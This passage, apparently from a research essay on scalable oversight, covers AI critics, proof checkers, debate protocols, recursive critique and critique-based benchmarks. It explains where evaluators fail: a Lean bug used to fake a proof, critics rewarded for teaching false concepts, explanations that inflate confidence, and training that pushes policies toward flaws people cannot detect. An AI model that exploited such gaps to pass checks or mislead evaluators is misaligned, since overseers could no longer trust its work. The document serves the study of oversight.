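
The critic made the opposite mistake on the third problem. It rejected every draft, though the referees judged the result correct up to minor revisions. The problem is to find the values of $p$ for which a weighted average of coin flips, each giving 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, always has at least a $p$ chance of being $p$ or more. ProofCouncil ruled out many values and proved that some others work, including $p = 1/k$ for any whole number $k$.

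A complete answer may be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost forty years, and the human solution was also partial. Perhaps the critic rejected the drafts because they didn't fully answer the question, while the referees knew how much anyone could reasonably expect. If so, they disagreed about how complete an answer had to be, not about whether a step was wrong.

ProofCouncil has since done better. It passed nine of ten problems in First Proof's October round, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), though the problems and scoring rules were different.

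### What a proof checker takes over

With a proof checker, a disputed step can be confirmed by a tool instead of a specialist. Lean, for example, checks every inference, so no person has to. In August 2026, Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Wiles's published proof ran to 129 pages and took months of careful work to verify.

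People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is easy. One way to write it in Lean is:

```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first line specifies that the four numbers are natural numbers and that *n* is greater than 2, the second that the other three are positive, and the third that the equation never holds. A program also confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one in Mathlib. But even short statements can be misleading. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a reader who doesn't know this could misunderstand a theorem that uses subtraction.

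Other statements need a specialist. A First Proof problem in topology takes about a page to define a new kind of object, and its author thought understanding the definition was the main challenge. SiliconANGLE (2026) similarly notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement of each of ten OpenAI results matches the original problem.

Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on open problems from working mathematicians and received reviews of 21 results. No reviewer reported that a claimed solution was mathematically false, but two solutions answered an easier question than the one the mathematician had in mind. ProofCouncil's critic was unlikely to catch this because it read the question the same way as the solution's author. A proof checker would also miss it if the formal statement contained the same misunderstanding.

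The formal proof may also cover less than the written one. ProofCouncil improved a bound for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI system translated the main parts of the proof into Lean. The Lean version proves roughly how fast a certain quantity grows, but only the written proof supports the most precise bound.

People also have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits used the bug described above to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Running the function one way showed that a piece of text was empty, and running it another way showed that the same text was not. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so this was enough to prove the theorem.

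The bug was outside the kernel, the core part of Lean that checks proofs. The trick used an optional command that tells Lean to trust its compiler as well. This appears as an extra assumption when Lean lists what a proof depends on, so an evaluator can rule out the trick with a single command. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders.

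Proof checkers can do the same for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned such tests into proofs and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

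For 239 of these tests, the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) run to 180 million lines. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work.

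When no critic can find an input that crashes a program, the evaluator still can't be sure that none exists. A proof settles the question only for what it covers, which here is the tested parts of each library, running on a model of a particular processor and operating system.

It also covers only crashes and similar failures. Anthropic's dashboard includes a flaw in wolfSSL, another encryption library, that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A program could accept a forged certificate and finish normally, so a proof that it never crashes wouldn't rule out this flaw. Someone has to decide which properties matter and check that their formal versions capture what was intended.

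### Flaws that nobody can confirm yet

Proof checkers are much less useful for long-run consequences. Testing a drug's effects over twenty years requires a twenty-year trial. A detailed simulation of the body might give an earlier answer, but people would then have to confirm that the simulation is right about effects nobody has observed. Confirmation will eventually become possible, but by then patients may have taken the drug for years.

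Some judgements also rest on concepts that people don't have. A physicist in 1880 who believed in the aether had instruments and colleagues, but would have needed new ideas to see what was wrong. If an AI system invented new concepts, a proof checker could confirm a theorem about them, but people might not be able to tell whether the theorem answered their question.

No one can give a confirmed example of a flaw in the top grade today, because confirming it would move it to a lower grade. The unproved "fact" in ProofCouncil's matroid solution isn't an example, since it is probably true. The best evidence comes from past errors that people could confirm only later, such as the belief in the aether. Simpson's objection is a less certain case, because any expert who studied it without a stake in the answer may have been able to confirm it.

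One can also deduce that such errors exist without identifying any. Suppose one AI system reports that a new drug will damage most patients' livers within twenty years, and another reports that it won't. One of the reports is wrong, and nobody can now confirm which. Anyone can construct a pair like this about any question that people can't yet answer, so the top grade contains at least some errors. It is much harder to establish how often such errors occur in work that people rely on, because an evaluator usually sees only one of the two reports.

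## Whether a critic can teach the evaluator enough

A critique can include an explanation, and an evaluator who learns from it may be able to confirm a flaw they couldn't confirm before. If critics taught well enough, the ceiling would rise. How far depends on what evaluators learn from explanations and whether they can tell a sound explanation from a false one.

### Facts, concepts and confidence

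One First Proof solution overlooked the word "almost" in a theorem about almost every starting state. Some readers need a critic only to quote the theorem, because they already know why that word matters.

Other readers lack a concept, such as what "almost every" means in mathematics. The critic could ask them to imagine throwing a dart with an infinitely fine point at a line. The chance of hitting the exact midpoint is zero, even though the midpoint is on the line. A theorem about almost every point might therefore fail at the midpoint, so a proof that starts at the midpoint can't rely on that theorem. Someone who understands this can recognise the same mistake in other proofs. Some concepts take longer to teach, and the experts in OpenAI's physics debates relied on ideas that they couldn't get across to a layperson in the time available.

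An explanation can also make readers more confident without teaching them anything. A fluent paragraph of technical terms might convince them that a proof fails even if the proof is sound.

Suppose evaluators accept 20% of true objections and 20% of false ones. A lesson that teaches the right concept might raise the first figure to 70% and lower the second to 10%. An explanation that only raises confidence might raise both to 60%. In an experiment that used only true objections, both would look like successes.

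### Teaching new ideas to chess grandmasters

The best evidence that an AI system can teach experts something new comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025, first released in 2023).

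AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers, and found concepts as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for weights, most of them zero, that separated the chosen line from the others.
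3. They found more positions that fitted the same weights and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves there as the final version. If a concept was useful, this student should improve on the remaining positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

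Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
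| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game.

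Chess made the lesson easy to test. The researchers had plenty of new positions and a record of centuries of human play, which showed what people already knew. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure whether the grandmasters learned its ideas, not whether the ideas were good. We have reason to think they were good because AlphaZero plays better than any person, which anyone can confirm by seeing who wins.

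The study's main weakness is that it had no human comparison group. The researchers also trained their AI student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than it did with a concept. They didn't give random positions to any grandmasters, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

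The grandmasters also learned from examples, whereas a critic usually has to put its objection into words. The researchers found it hard to describe the concepts without oversimplifying them. They chose grandmasters because the best players seemed most likely to grasp new ideas, and other people might need a different kind of teaching.

### Mathematicians learning from AI proofs

Mathematicians had to learn from AI on a much larger scale after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results, including a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros of certain functions that number theorists use to study primes. If any existed, primes would behave very differently from what mathematicians expect. Some mathematicians had spent decades trying to rule them out.

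Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly people simplified the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford got a much simpler version by talking with OpenAI's Astra model, and it was public by 19 October, 13 days after the release. By early November, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, had a three-page version. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who put together another version, first asks an AI system to explain the new ideas, then tries to fill in the details alone and returns with questions when he gets stuck.

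Teaching is most useful in cases like this. Kerr relies on the AI to find the idea but not to confirm that it is correct, because a wrong explanation would probably leave a gap that Kerr couldn't fill. Anyone with the right background can check a three-page proof without trusting the model that helped write it.

Other results have been harder to learn from. When Dana Moshkovitz began reading the proof of the unique games conjecture, she asked Astra to state two basic properties of one of the proof's main components. Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the results were yet understood by any person.

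In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three later AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. One, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a readable proof. Another, on a related set of equations, had a clear strategy but needed a better write-up. The last, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, existed only as computer code. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, although mathematicians could at least question Levent Alpöge, who had produced it with Anthropic's model.

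In all these cases, people learn why something is true. Understanding an objection should often take less learning, because the evaluator needs only the ideas that bear on the disputed step.

### When explanations only raise confidence

Making an AI system's work easier to follow doesn't necessarily help people find its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking an AI agent that looks things up on the web. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

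In the first, participants saw a long record of the agent's steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. But each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

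The researchers then improved the checklist, linked it to the full record and tested it against the record alone. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7:

| | Record alone | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
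| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The checklist helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them. The number of wrong answers they accepted is inferred from the study's averages. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people rejected two fewer right answers. With the record alone, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. This difference disappeared with the checklist, so people's confidence no longer helped show which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

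With so few participants, the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the two displays. The checklist gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it. A critic that checked the requirements independently might have done better. The results are therefore stronger evidence against explanations from the policy than against explanations from a critic.

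Other experiments had similar results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people clearly benefited only when they saw the AI's evidence without its reasoning or verdict, perhaps because they could use that evidence against the AI's conclusion as well as for it.

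### Testing a lesson

People can't judge a new concept until they have learned enough to test it, and until then they have to take the teacher's word for it. A critic trained to get its objections accepted will be rewarded for teaching a false concept if the concept makes those objections more convincing. This can do more damage than a single false objection, because evaluators may go on to apply the concept to other work.

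One safeguard is to have the learner make predictions about new cases. After the lesson about "almost every" point, a reader could say whether a theorem about almost every number must hold for the square root of 2. It doesn't have to, because that number may be one of the exceptions. A reader who had only become more confident would do no better on such questions than before the lesson. Guessing gives about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten out of ten yes-or-no questions right.

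The answers used to test the learner have to come from somewhere other than the teacher. Otherwise, a good score shows only that the learner absorbed the lesson. Chess games and scientific experiments can provide such answers, but nobody yet has them for a drug's effects twenty years from now. A learner can also pass many tests with a false concept. Theories based on the aether correctly predicted much of how light behaves, so a physicist who learned them in 1880 would have done well on most questions that experiments could then settle.

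Evaluators can also consult another critic. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising mathematical argument before reading it critically. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors are not independent.

How often two models are both wrong depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each teaches a false lesson 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong 5% of the time. Models that learned from the same data, or from the approval of the same evaluators, could easily share errors. And if the two disagree about a concept the learner doesn't understand, the learner knows only that at least one of them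 is wrong.

Another check is to apply the new idea to a problem whose answer people already know. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposes an exercise of this kind for the arguments about Landau–Siegel zeros. It concerns number systems that extend the whole numbers by including the square root of a negative number, $-d$. In some of these systems, numbers no longer break down into primes in only one way. With $d = 5$, for example,

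$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1 + \sqrt{-5})(1 - \sqrt{-5})$$

Factorisation stays unique for exactly nine values of $d$, the largest being 163. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth. Each new argument about Landau–Siegel zeros should also give an upper limit on a hypothetical tenth value, without using Heegner's method. Tao suggests using AI tools to work out these limits so that mathematicians can compare the strength of the arguments.

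The same exercise could expose a mistake. An argument that ruled out every value above 100 must be wrong, since 163 is one of the nine. But an argument that gave a sensible limit here could still fail elsewhere. An AI teacher has probably also seen the known answers in its training data, so it could present a false idea in a way that fits them. The evaluator needs the idea for cases where nobody knows the answer, and those may differ from the familiar cases in ways that make the idea fail.

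### Whether people can learn fast enough

Even sound lessons take time to learn, and AI systems produce new work quickly. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI spread its October release of 372 results over 719 files without properly crediting earlier ideas. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found some tremendous ideas in the papers but thought the papers were atrociously written and some were wrong. Readers therefore had to work out what was new and what was mistaken before they could learn from the release.

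The next advance may arrive before people have absorbed the last one. Nine days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the company Axiom Math extended the proof's method to a wider family of functions in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). In the Persiflage blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari expects many results of similar significance if AI keeps improving as fast as it did over the past year.

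In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight argues that as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, there is a limit to how fast a person can go, however good the AI is. Dynomight estimates that AI has made their own mathematical work about 50% more productive, and thinks people could go much faster while staying involved.

Learning is more affordable if one lesson helps with many flaws. Let $L$ be the time it takes to learn a concept, $k$ the number of objections that depend on it, and $c$ the time needed to confirm each objection afterwards. The average time per objection is

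$$\frac{L}{k} + c$$

If a concept takes 40 hours to learn and each objection then takes 15 minutes to confirm, an evaluator needs more than 40 hours to confirm a single objection. With 200 objections, the average falls to 27 minutes each. Simpler explanations reduce the learning time $L$, as the three-page proof did for number theorists. Developers can also try to reduce the confirmation time $c$ by training models to write work that is easier to check.

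The most important factor, then, is how often the work requires a new concept. Suppose ten specialists each spend 20 hours a week learning, and each concept takes one of them 40 hours. Together they can learn five concepts a week. If the outputs together required only three new concepts a week, the specialists could keep up with any number of them, provided they had enough time left to confirm the objections. If the outputs required twenty, the specialists would fall behind even with a teacher that halved their learning time.

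Training can also make each lesson less useful over time. Once evaluators learn to confirm a certain kind of flaw, training rewards the policy for avoiding it. The flaws that remain will tend to require other concepts to confirm, which evaluators then have to learn.

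## Critiques of critiques and longer debates

Developers could give evaluators something easier to judge instead of teaching them more. One proposal adds a second critic that criticises the first critic's objection, then a third that criticises the second's. In another, the policy and the critic keep arguing until they disagree about only one small point.

### The recursive hypothesis

RLHF relies on the assumption that people can evaluate an answer more easily than they can produce it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied misleading answers after RLHF), extends this assumption to critiques. A critique is also something a person produces, so judging one should be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique should be easier still. If so, people could supervise work far beyond their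 own ability by moving up enough levels. For example, a complex proof may be hard to review directly, but a critique of it has already picked out the key steps. Wen and colleagues also compare evaluators to managers, who review their subordinates' assessments rather than every detail.

The comparison with managers also suggests how the hypothesis could fail. A manager who can't follow one engineer's objection may not follow another engineer's reply either, and may side with whoever sounds more experienced.

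### Exam questions at several levels

The first experiment involved 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. For each question:

1. Two people each chose an answer and explained their reasoning.
2. Two people each read both answers, wrote a critique of them and gave their own answer.
3. One person read all of this, wrote a critique of the two critiques and gave a final answer.

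The third step draws on five pieces of work, so Wen and colleagues compared it with two kinds of vote that took the same effort, one among five separate answers and the other among three critiques of the same two answers.

| Task | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Best equal-effort vote | Minutes at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8 |
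| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 |

Accuracy rose at every level, and the last person needed less time than the first except in mathematics. But these times cover only one person's work. In English, a critique of critiques took about 87 minutes in total, compared with 18 for a single answer. Most of the gain disappears when the comparison is with a vote that took equal effort. Each question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the extra level gained more than about one question in 64 only in mathematics.

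People did more than count the earlier answers, since taking a simple majority would have been 3 to 9 points less accurate. Wen and colleagues also tried a third level of critique on two tasks, and accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best equal-effort votes. These are the best results for the recursive hypothesis, but each lead was only two or three questions.

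A second experiment used harder questions, on which people working alone scored 44% in mathematics and 34% in English. AI models from the Qwen2.5 family wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person supplied only the last level:

| Task and model size | Person critiques the answers | Person critiques the critiques | Person works at the third level | Model's own verdict before the third level |
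|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| English, 7 billion | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| English, 72 billion | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

People did far better with the model's work than without it, but much of the gain could come from adopting its answers. At the third level, they beat the model's own last verdict by at most 3.9 points and once fell slightly below it. They did worse at the third level than at the second in three of the four rows. Wen and colleagues report no equal-effort vote for this experiment, and they removed questions that the model always got wrong, where its critiques would have been least likely to reveal the error.

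In a third experiment, AI models replaced the human evaluators. One model answered mathematics problems and criticised its own answers, and a critic of a different size gave the final verdict. A reward model trained on these verdicts then chose among new answers. Higher-level critiques generally led to better choices when the critic was smaller than the model it supervised, a situation similar to a person supervising a superhuman model. A larger critic did better by judging the answers directly, perhaps because the weaker model's critiques misled it. In a separate test, several ready-made models mostly failed to improve on their first answers at any level of critique, though current models may well do better.

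Extra levels of critique seem most useful when people could have confirmed a flaw but missed it or didn't know where to look. They can also expose an invented objection, such as when the second critic points to a line of code that the first one skipped. They don't much help readers who lack a necessary concept. If one critic says a proof fails because "almost every" allows exceptions, and another replies that the exceptions don't matter here, readers who don't understand the phrase have two arguments they can't assess.

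### Narrowing a dispute

In the exam experiments, the person at the top had to read everything below and answer the original question. A debate can instead drop whatever the two sides agree on. In their 2026 paper on cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a simple game that does this for logical circuits. In ordinary language, it has two rules:

- If the policy claims that all of several things are true, the critic picks one that it thinks is false.
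- If the policy claims that at least one of several things is true, the policy picks one that it thinks is true.

With two options at each move, twenty moves lead to one of about a million facts, and the judge checks only that one. Each switch between "all" and "at least one" corresponds to another level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Suppose a policy drafts a 300-page supply contract and reports that every payment the buyer might owe has an upper limit. The critic objects that the penalties in clause 112 have none. The evaluator is a manager with ten minutes to spare. Clause 112 is easy to read, but a limit could be anywhere in the contract, so the manager can't confirm the objection as it stands. The debate continues:

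1. The policy replies that clause 9 limits these penalties, because it caps all "Charges" at $2 million.
2. The critic answers that "Charges" doesn't include penalties under clause 112.
3. The policy insists that it does.
4. The manager turns to the definition on page 4. It covers only sums due under clauses 41 and 58, so the manager rejects the contract.

The manager has read three short passages and does not need to read the rest of the contract, because the policy would have named a limit that applied if there were one. This inference depends on the policy searching the contract well and trying to win. If it overlooked a real limit, it would lose a debate that it should have won.

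Longer debates don't always help. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little, probably because the critic's first objection was usually small enough to check. Narrowing a debate to a single step can also settle the wrong question. In their pilot debates on mathematics problems, models often reached the right answer through illogical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, so refuting one of these steps doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Elasky and colleagues suggest using problems with marking schemes that give credit for individual steps.

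### When every smaller claim needs the same idea

Now suppose the judge is a physicist in 1880 who believes in the aether, and the critic understands special relativity:

1. The policy says that light is a wave in the aether, so its measured speed must depend on how fast the observer is moving.
2. The critic says that there is no aether and that everyone measures the same speed.
3. The policy replies with a lamp that flashes in the middle of a moving railway carriage. If everyone measures the same speed, a passenger will find that the light reaches both ends at once. Someone on the platform, who sees the back wall moving towards the light, will find that it reaches the back first. The policy says they can't both be right.
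4. The critic says that they are. Two distant events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another.

The debate has narrowed a dispute about the nature of light to one short sentence, and the physicist will almost certainly reject it. Splitting the claim further won't help. The physicist might ask how the two observers set their clocks, and the critic could answer that they use light signals. But then the physicist would have to decide whether those signals travel at the same speed for both observers, which was the original dispute. The physicist would judge other small claims, about lengths or the order of events, by the same assumption that time is the same for everyone. The critic could propose an experiment or try to teach the physicist relativity, but either would give the physicist something that more rounds of argument can't.

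A judge who lacks a concept can still catch some lies about it. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a commenter considers translation by a model that learned from text in only one language, and suspects that a false claim would soon lead to a contradiction. Suppose the policy says that a foreign word means "river" when it means "door". The critic could find a sentence that, under this translation, describes someone locking a river. A judge who doesn't know the language could see the problem, provided the debaters agree on the other words. But the critic couldn't expose a mistranslation this way if it fit every sentence the critic could find.

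### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory of debate gave the honest side unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the honest side can win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge also does little work, which is why they call the method doubly efficient. Under suitable conditions, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

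The simplest version is cross-examination, in which one side writes out its steps and the other points to a mistake. Another version allows for disagreement among people:

1. At each step, the first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. The debaters choose an answer at random with that probability. Each supplies part of the random number, so neither can rig the choice.
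3. The second debater can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability.
4. The judge then polls people about that step alone. If the first debater said there was a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study, it wins if close to 75% of them do.

The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in those judgements. If changing each probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K\delta$, the number of judgements grows with $K^2$. A conclusion based on the average of many studies may have a small $K$, but in a long argument where every step has to hold, $K$ can be about as large as the number of steps. Even with $K = 1$, the published procedure is designed to detect errors of 1 in 600 in a stated probability, which takes about 20 million human answers. A number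 of judgements that doesn't grow can therefore still be large, although proofs often use far larger numbers than a practical system would need.

The theorems cover only arguments that people could verify by reading the entire transcript. Nobody has to read it all, but people must be able to judge each step. As in prover-estimator debate, people's answers define what counts as correct, so the honest debater has to predict any mistake that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could work when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

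Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, offer a partial answer. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and design procedures that need only one model. Some of these procedures work for conclusions that would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements changed. The judge can then check a random sample, as with the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. People's mistakes, even shared ones, also leave such a conclusion unchanged if they affect no more than that fraction of the judgements. The 1880 dispute doesn't meet this condition, because its conclusion depends on one idea that the judge gets wrong.

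Some AI reasoning has steps that people can't judge until someone breaks them down. If each of a million steps needs a million smaller ones, debaters who expand only the step they disagree about write two million steps instead of a trillion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut doesn't work for obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate addresses that problem only for stable arguments.

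### How much the ceiling could rise

Debate is therefore most promising for flaws that take too long to confirm as a whole but can be broken into pieces that people can judge. If a critic can find such a flaw, a debate might reduce months of checking to a few minutes. Debate can't do this when even the smallest pieces require a concept that the evaluator lacks.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 100 had only unconfirmable flaws. Suppose debate can turn the flaws in 70 of these into something the evaluator can check. The flawed share of accepted outputs would fall from 14.3% to 4.8%. If each further round of training still doubled the ratio of flawed to sound outputs, flawed outputs would become the majority after five rounds instead of three.

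The share of flaws that can be broken down this way probably varies widely across fields. Contracts, programs and proofs already consist largely of small pieces that refer to one another. But a judgement about how much ten papers reduce the risk from a new model may depend on how all the evidence fits together, so two debaters could agree about every paper and still disagree about the risk.

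## Rejecting work that cannot be checked

In a round of critique, as in the short form of debate that Saunders and colleagues describe, an output passes unless someone shows that it is flawed. Developers could reverse the burden of proof, so that an output fails unless someone can show the evaluator that it is sound. Pointing out a step that the evaluator can't check would then be a valid critique on its own.

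If evaluators reject work they can't check, a critic that knows of a deep flaw but can't demonstrate it can point to the faulty step and object that nothing supports it. The evaluator can often confirm this by trying to follow the step. This rule is safer than believing every objection that nobody can settle, because a critic that falsely calls a step uncheckable loses when the evaluator checks it. Mathematicians already work this way. The First Proof referees rejected the matroid solution because it left a crucial "fact" unproved, even though they thought the fact was probably true.

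In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the usual rule accepted all 600 sound outputs along with the 100 that had only unconfirmable flaws. Suppose the evaluator can verify 400 of the sound outputs and never mistakenly verifies a flawed one. The reversed rule accepts only those 400, so it rejects every flawed output but also rejects 200 sound ones.

Real evaluators make such mistakes. A physicist in 1880 would have considered an argument based on the aether well supported and accepted it. The rule works against flaws that evaluators know they can't rule out, but not against flaws in arguments they wrongly believe they have checked.

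### A benchmark without an answer key

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply part of this idea to comparing AI models. They expect that people will soon be unable to write hard enough test questions or verify the reference answers. Their method needs a "witness-admitting" domain, in which wrong answers have witnesses. A witness, such as a failing test or a counterexample to one claim in a proof, is a certificate of an error that someone can check by looking at only a short part of the answer. They note that subjective judgements lack this structure.

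The verifier is a person or model with a limited budget for checking. Given a question $q$, an answer $a$, a witness $w$ and a budget $B$, it returns one of three verdicts:

$$\text{Check}_V(w;\, q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

The definition requires that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness. Critics can make three kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the critic has to show | Result if the verifier upholds it |
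|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The answer contains a specific error | The answer fails |
| Ill-posedness | The question is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete | The question is dropped |
| Obscurity | A specific gap prevents anyone from checking the answer within the budget | The answer fails |

An answer is critique-resilient if no critic in a given group produces an incorrectness or obscurity claim that the verifier upholds within the budget. The obscurity claim shifts the burden of proof, since a critic can defeat an answer without showing that it is wrong. The shift is only partial because an answer still passes if nobody objects, and the benchmark leaves unresolved claims out of its results. Someone deciding whether to use a piece of work still has to accept or reject it when a claim is unresolved.

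### Eight models test each other

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus:

1. A model writes a question on one of 44 areas of mathematics and answers it. The other models look for faults in both, and one upheld objection disqualifies the question. The author gets up to five attempts.
2. Each of the other seven models answers the question.
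3. The author accepts each answer or objects to it.
4. After an objection, the two models debate for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote, and people settle the claim if the vote isn't unanimous.

After the first step, 1,897 pairings of a question and an answering model remained. The answering models gave no answer in 78 of these, and the authors accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The voting models upheld most of the objections unanimously, and only 44 claims about answers went to human adjudicators, who had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including AI, and could skip questions outside their competence.

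A statistical model turned the outcomes into scores. It gives each model a strength $\beta$ as an answerer and $\alpha$ as a question author, with an adjustment $\delta$ for each question. The chance that an answer survives is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \alpha - \delta)}}$$

RLHF reward models use the same kind of formula. Here, the scores correctly predicted 92% of outcomes on questions held back from the calculation, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ranking of answerers also correlated with the models' ranking on three mathematics competitions, at 0.82 to 0.85.

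Marro and colleagues then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking of answerers hardly changed. It didn't change at all when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator, even though GPT-3.5 had answered only 16% of the questions correctly. They conclude that judging a specific claim is easier than answering the question, so weak judges can reliably compare strong models.

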